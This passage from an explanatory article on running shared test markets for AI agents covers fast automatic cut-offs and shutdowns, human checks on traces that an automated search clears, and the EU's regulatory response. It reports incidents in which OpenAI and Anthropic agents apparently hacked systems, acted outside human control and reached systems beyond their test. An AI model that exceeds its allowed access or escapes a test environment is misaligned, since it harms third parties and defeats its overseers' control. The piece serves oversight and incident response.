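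Someone must also be able to stop an agent quickly. At 4.2 seconds per action, an agent can perform almost 430 actions in the half-hour it might take to reach an engineer. The operator therefore needs an automatic cut-off. If the agent runs on a remote endpoint, the cut-off ends only its access to the market, so the owner also needs an automatic shutdown and someone on call.

After an incident, participants should preserve their traces and have people check a sample of the traces an automated search clears. ITPro reports that Anthropic's first review relied on an AI agent to search its records and missed another incident. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misalignment and that OpenAI is developing a framework. For now, participants have to set their own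 deadlines for notifying one another and anyone outside the test whose systems an agent may have reached.

European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before making the incidents public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks such as cyber offences and AI acting outside human control. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more information. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to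 assess risks during internal research.

It is less clear how these rules would apply to a shared market, where the company that enters an agent often didn't train its model. The model's provider has duties under the Act but may not know about the test. The participation agreement should therefore name the person who will inform the provider, and any regulator, if an agent escapes the test environment.
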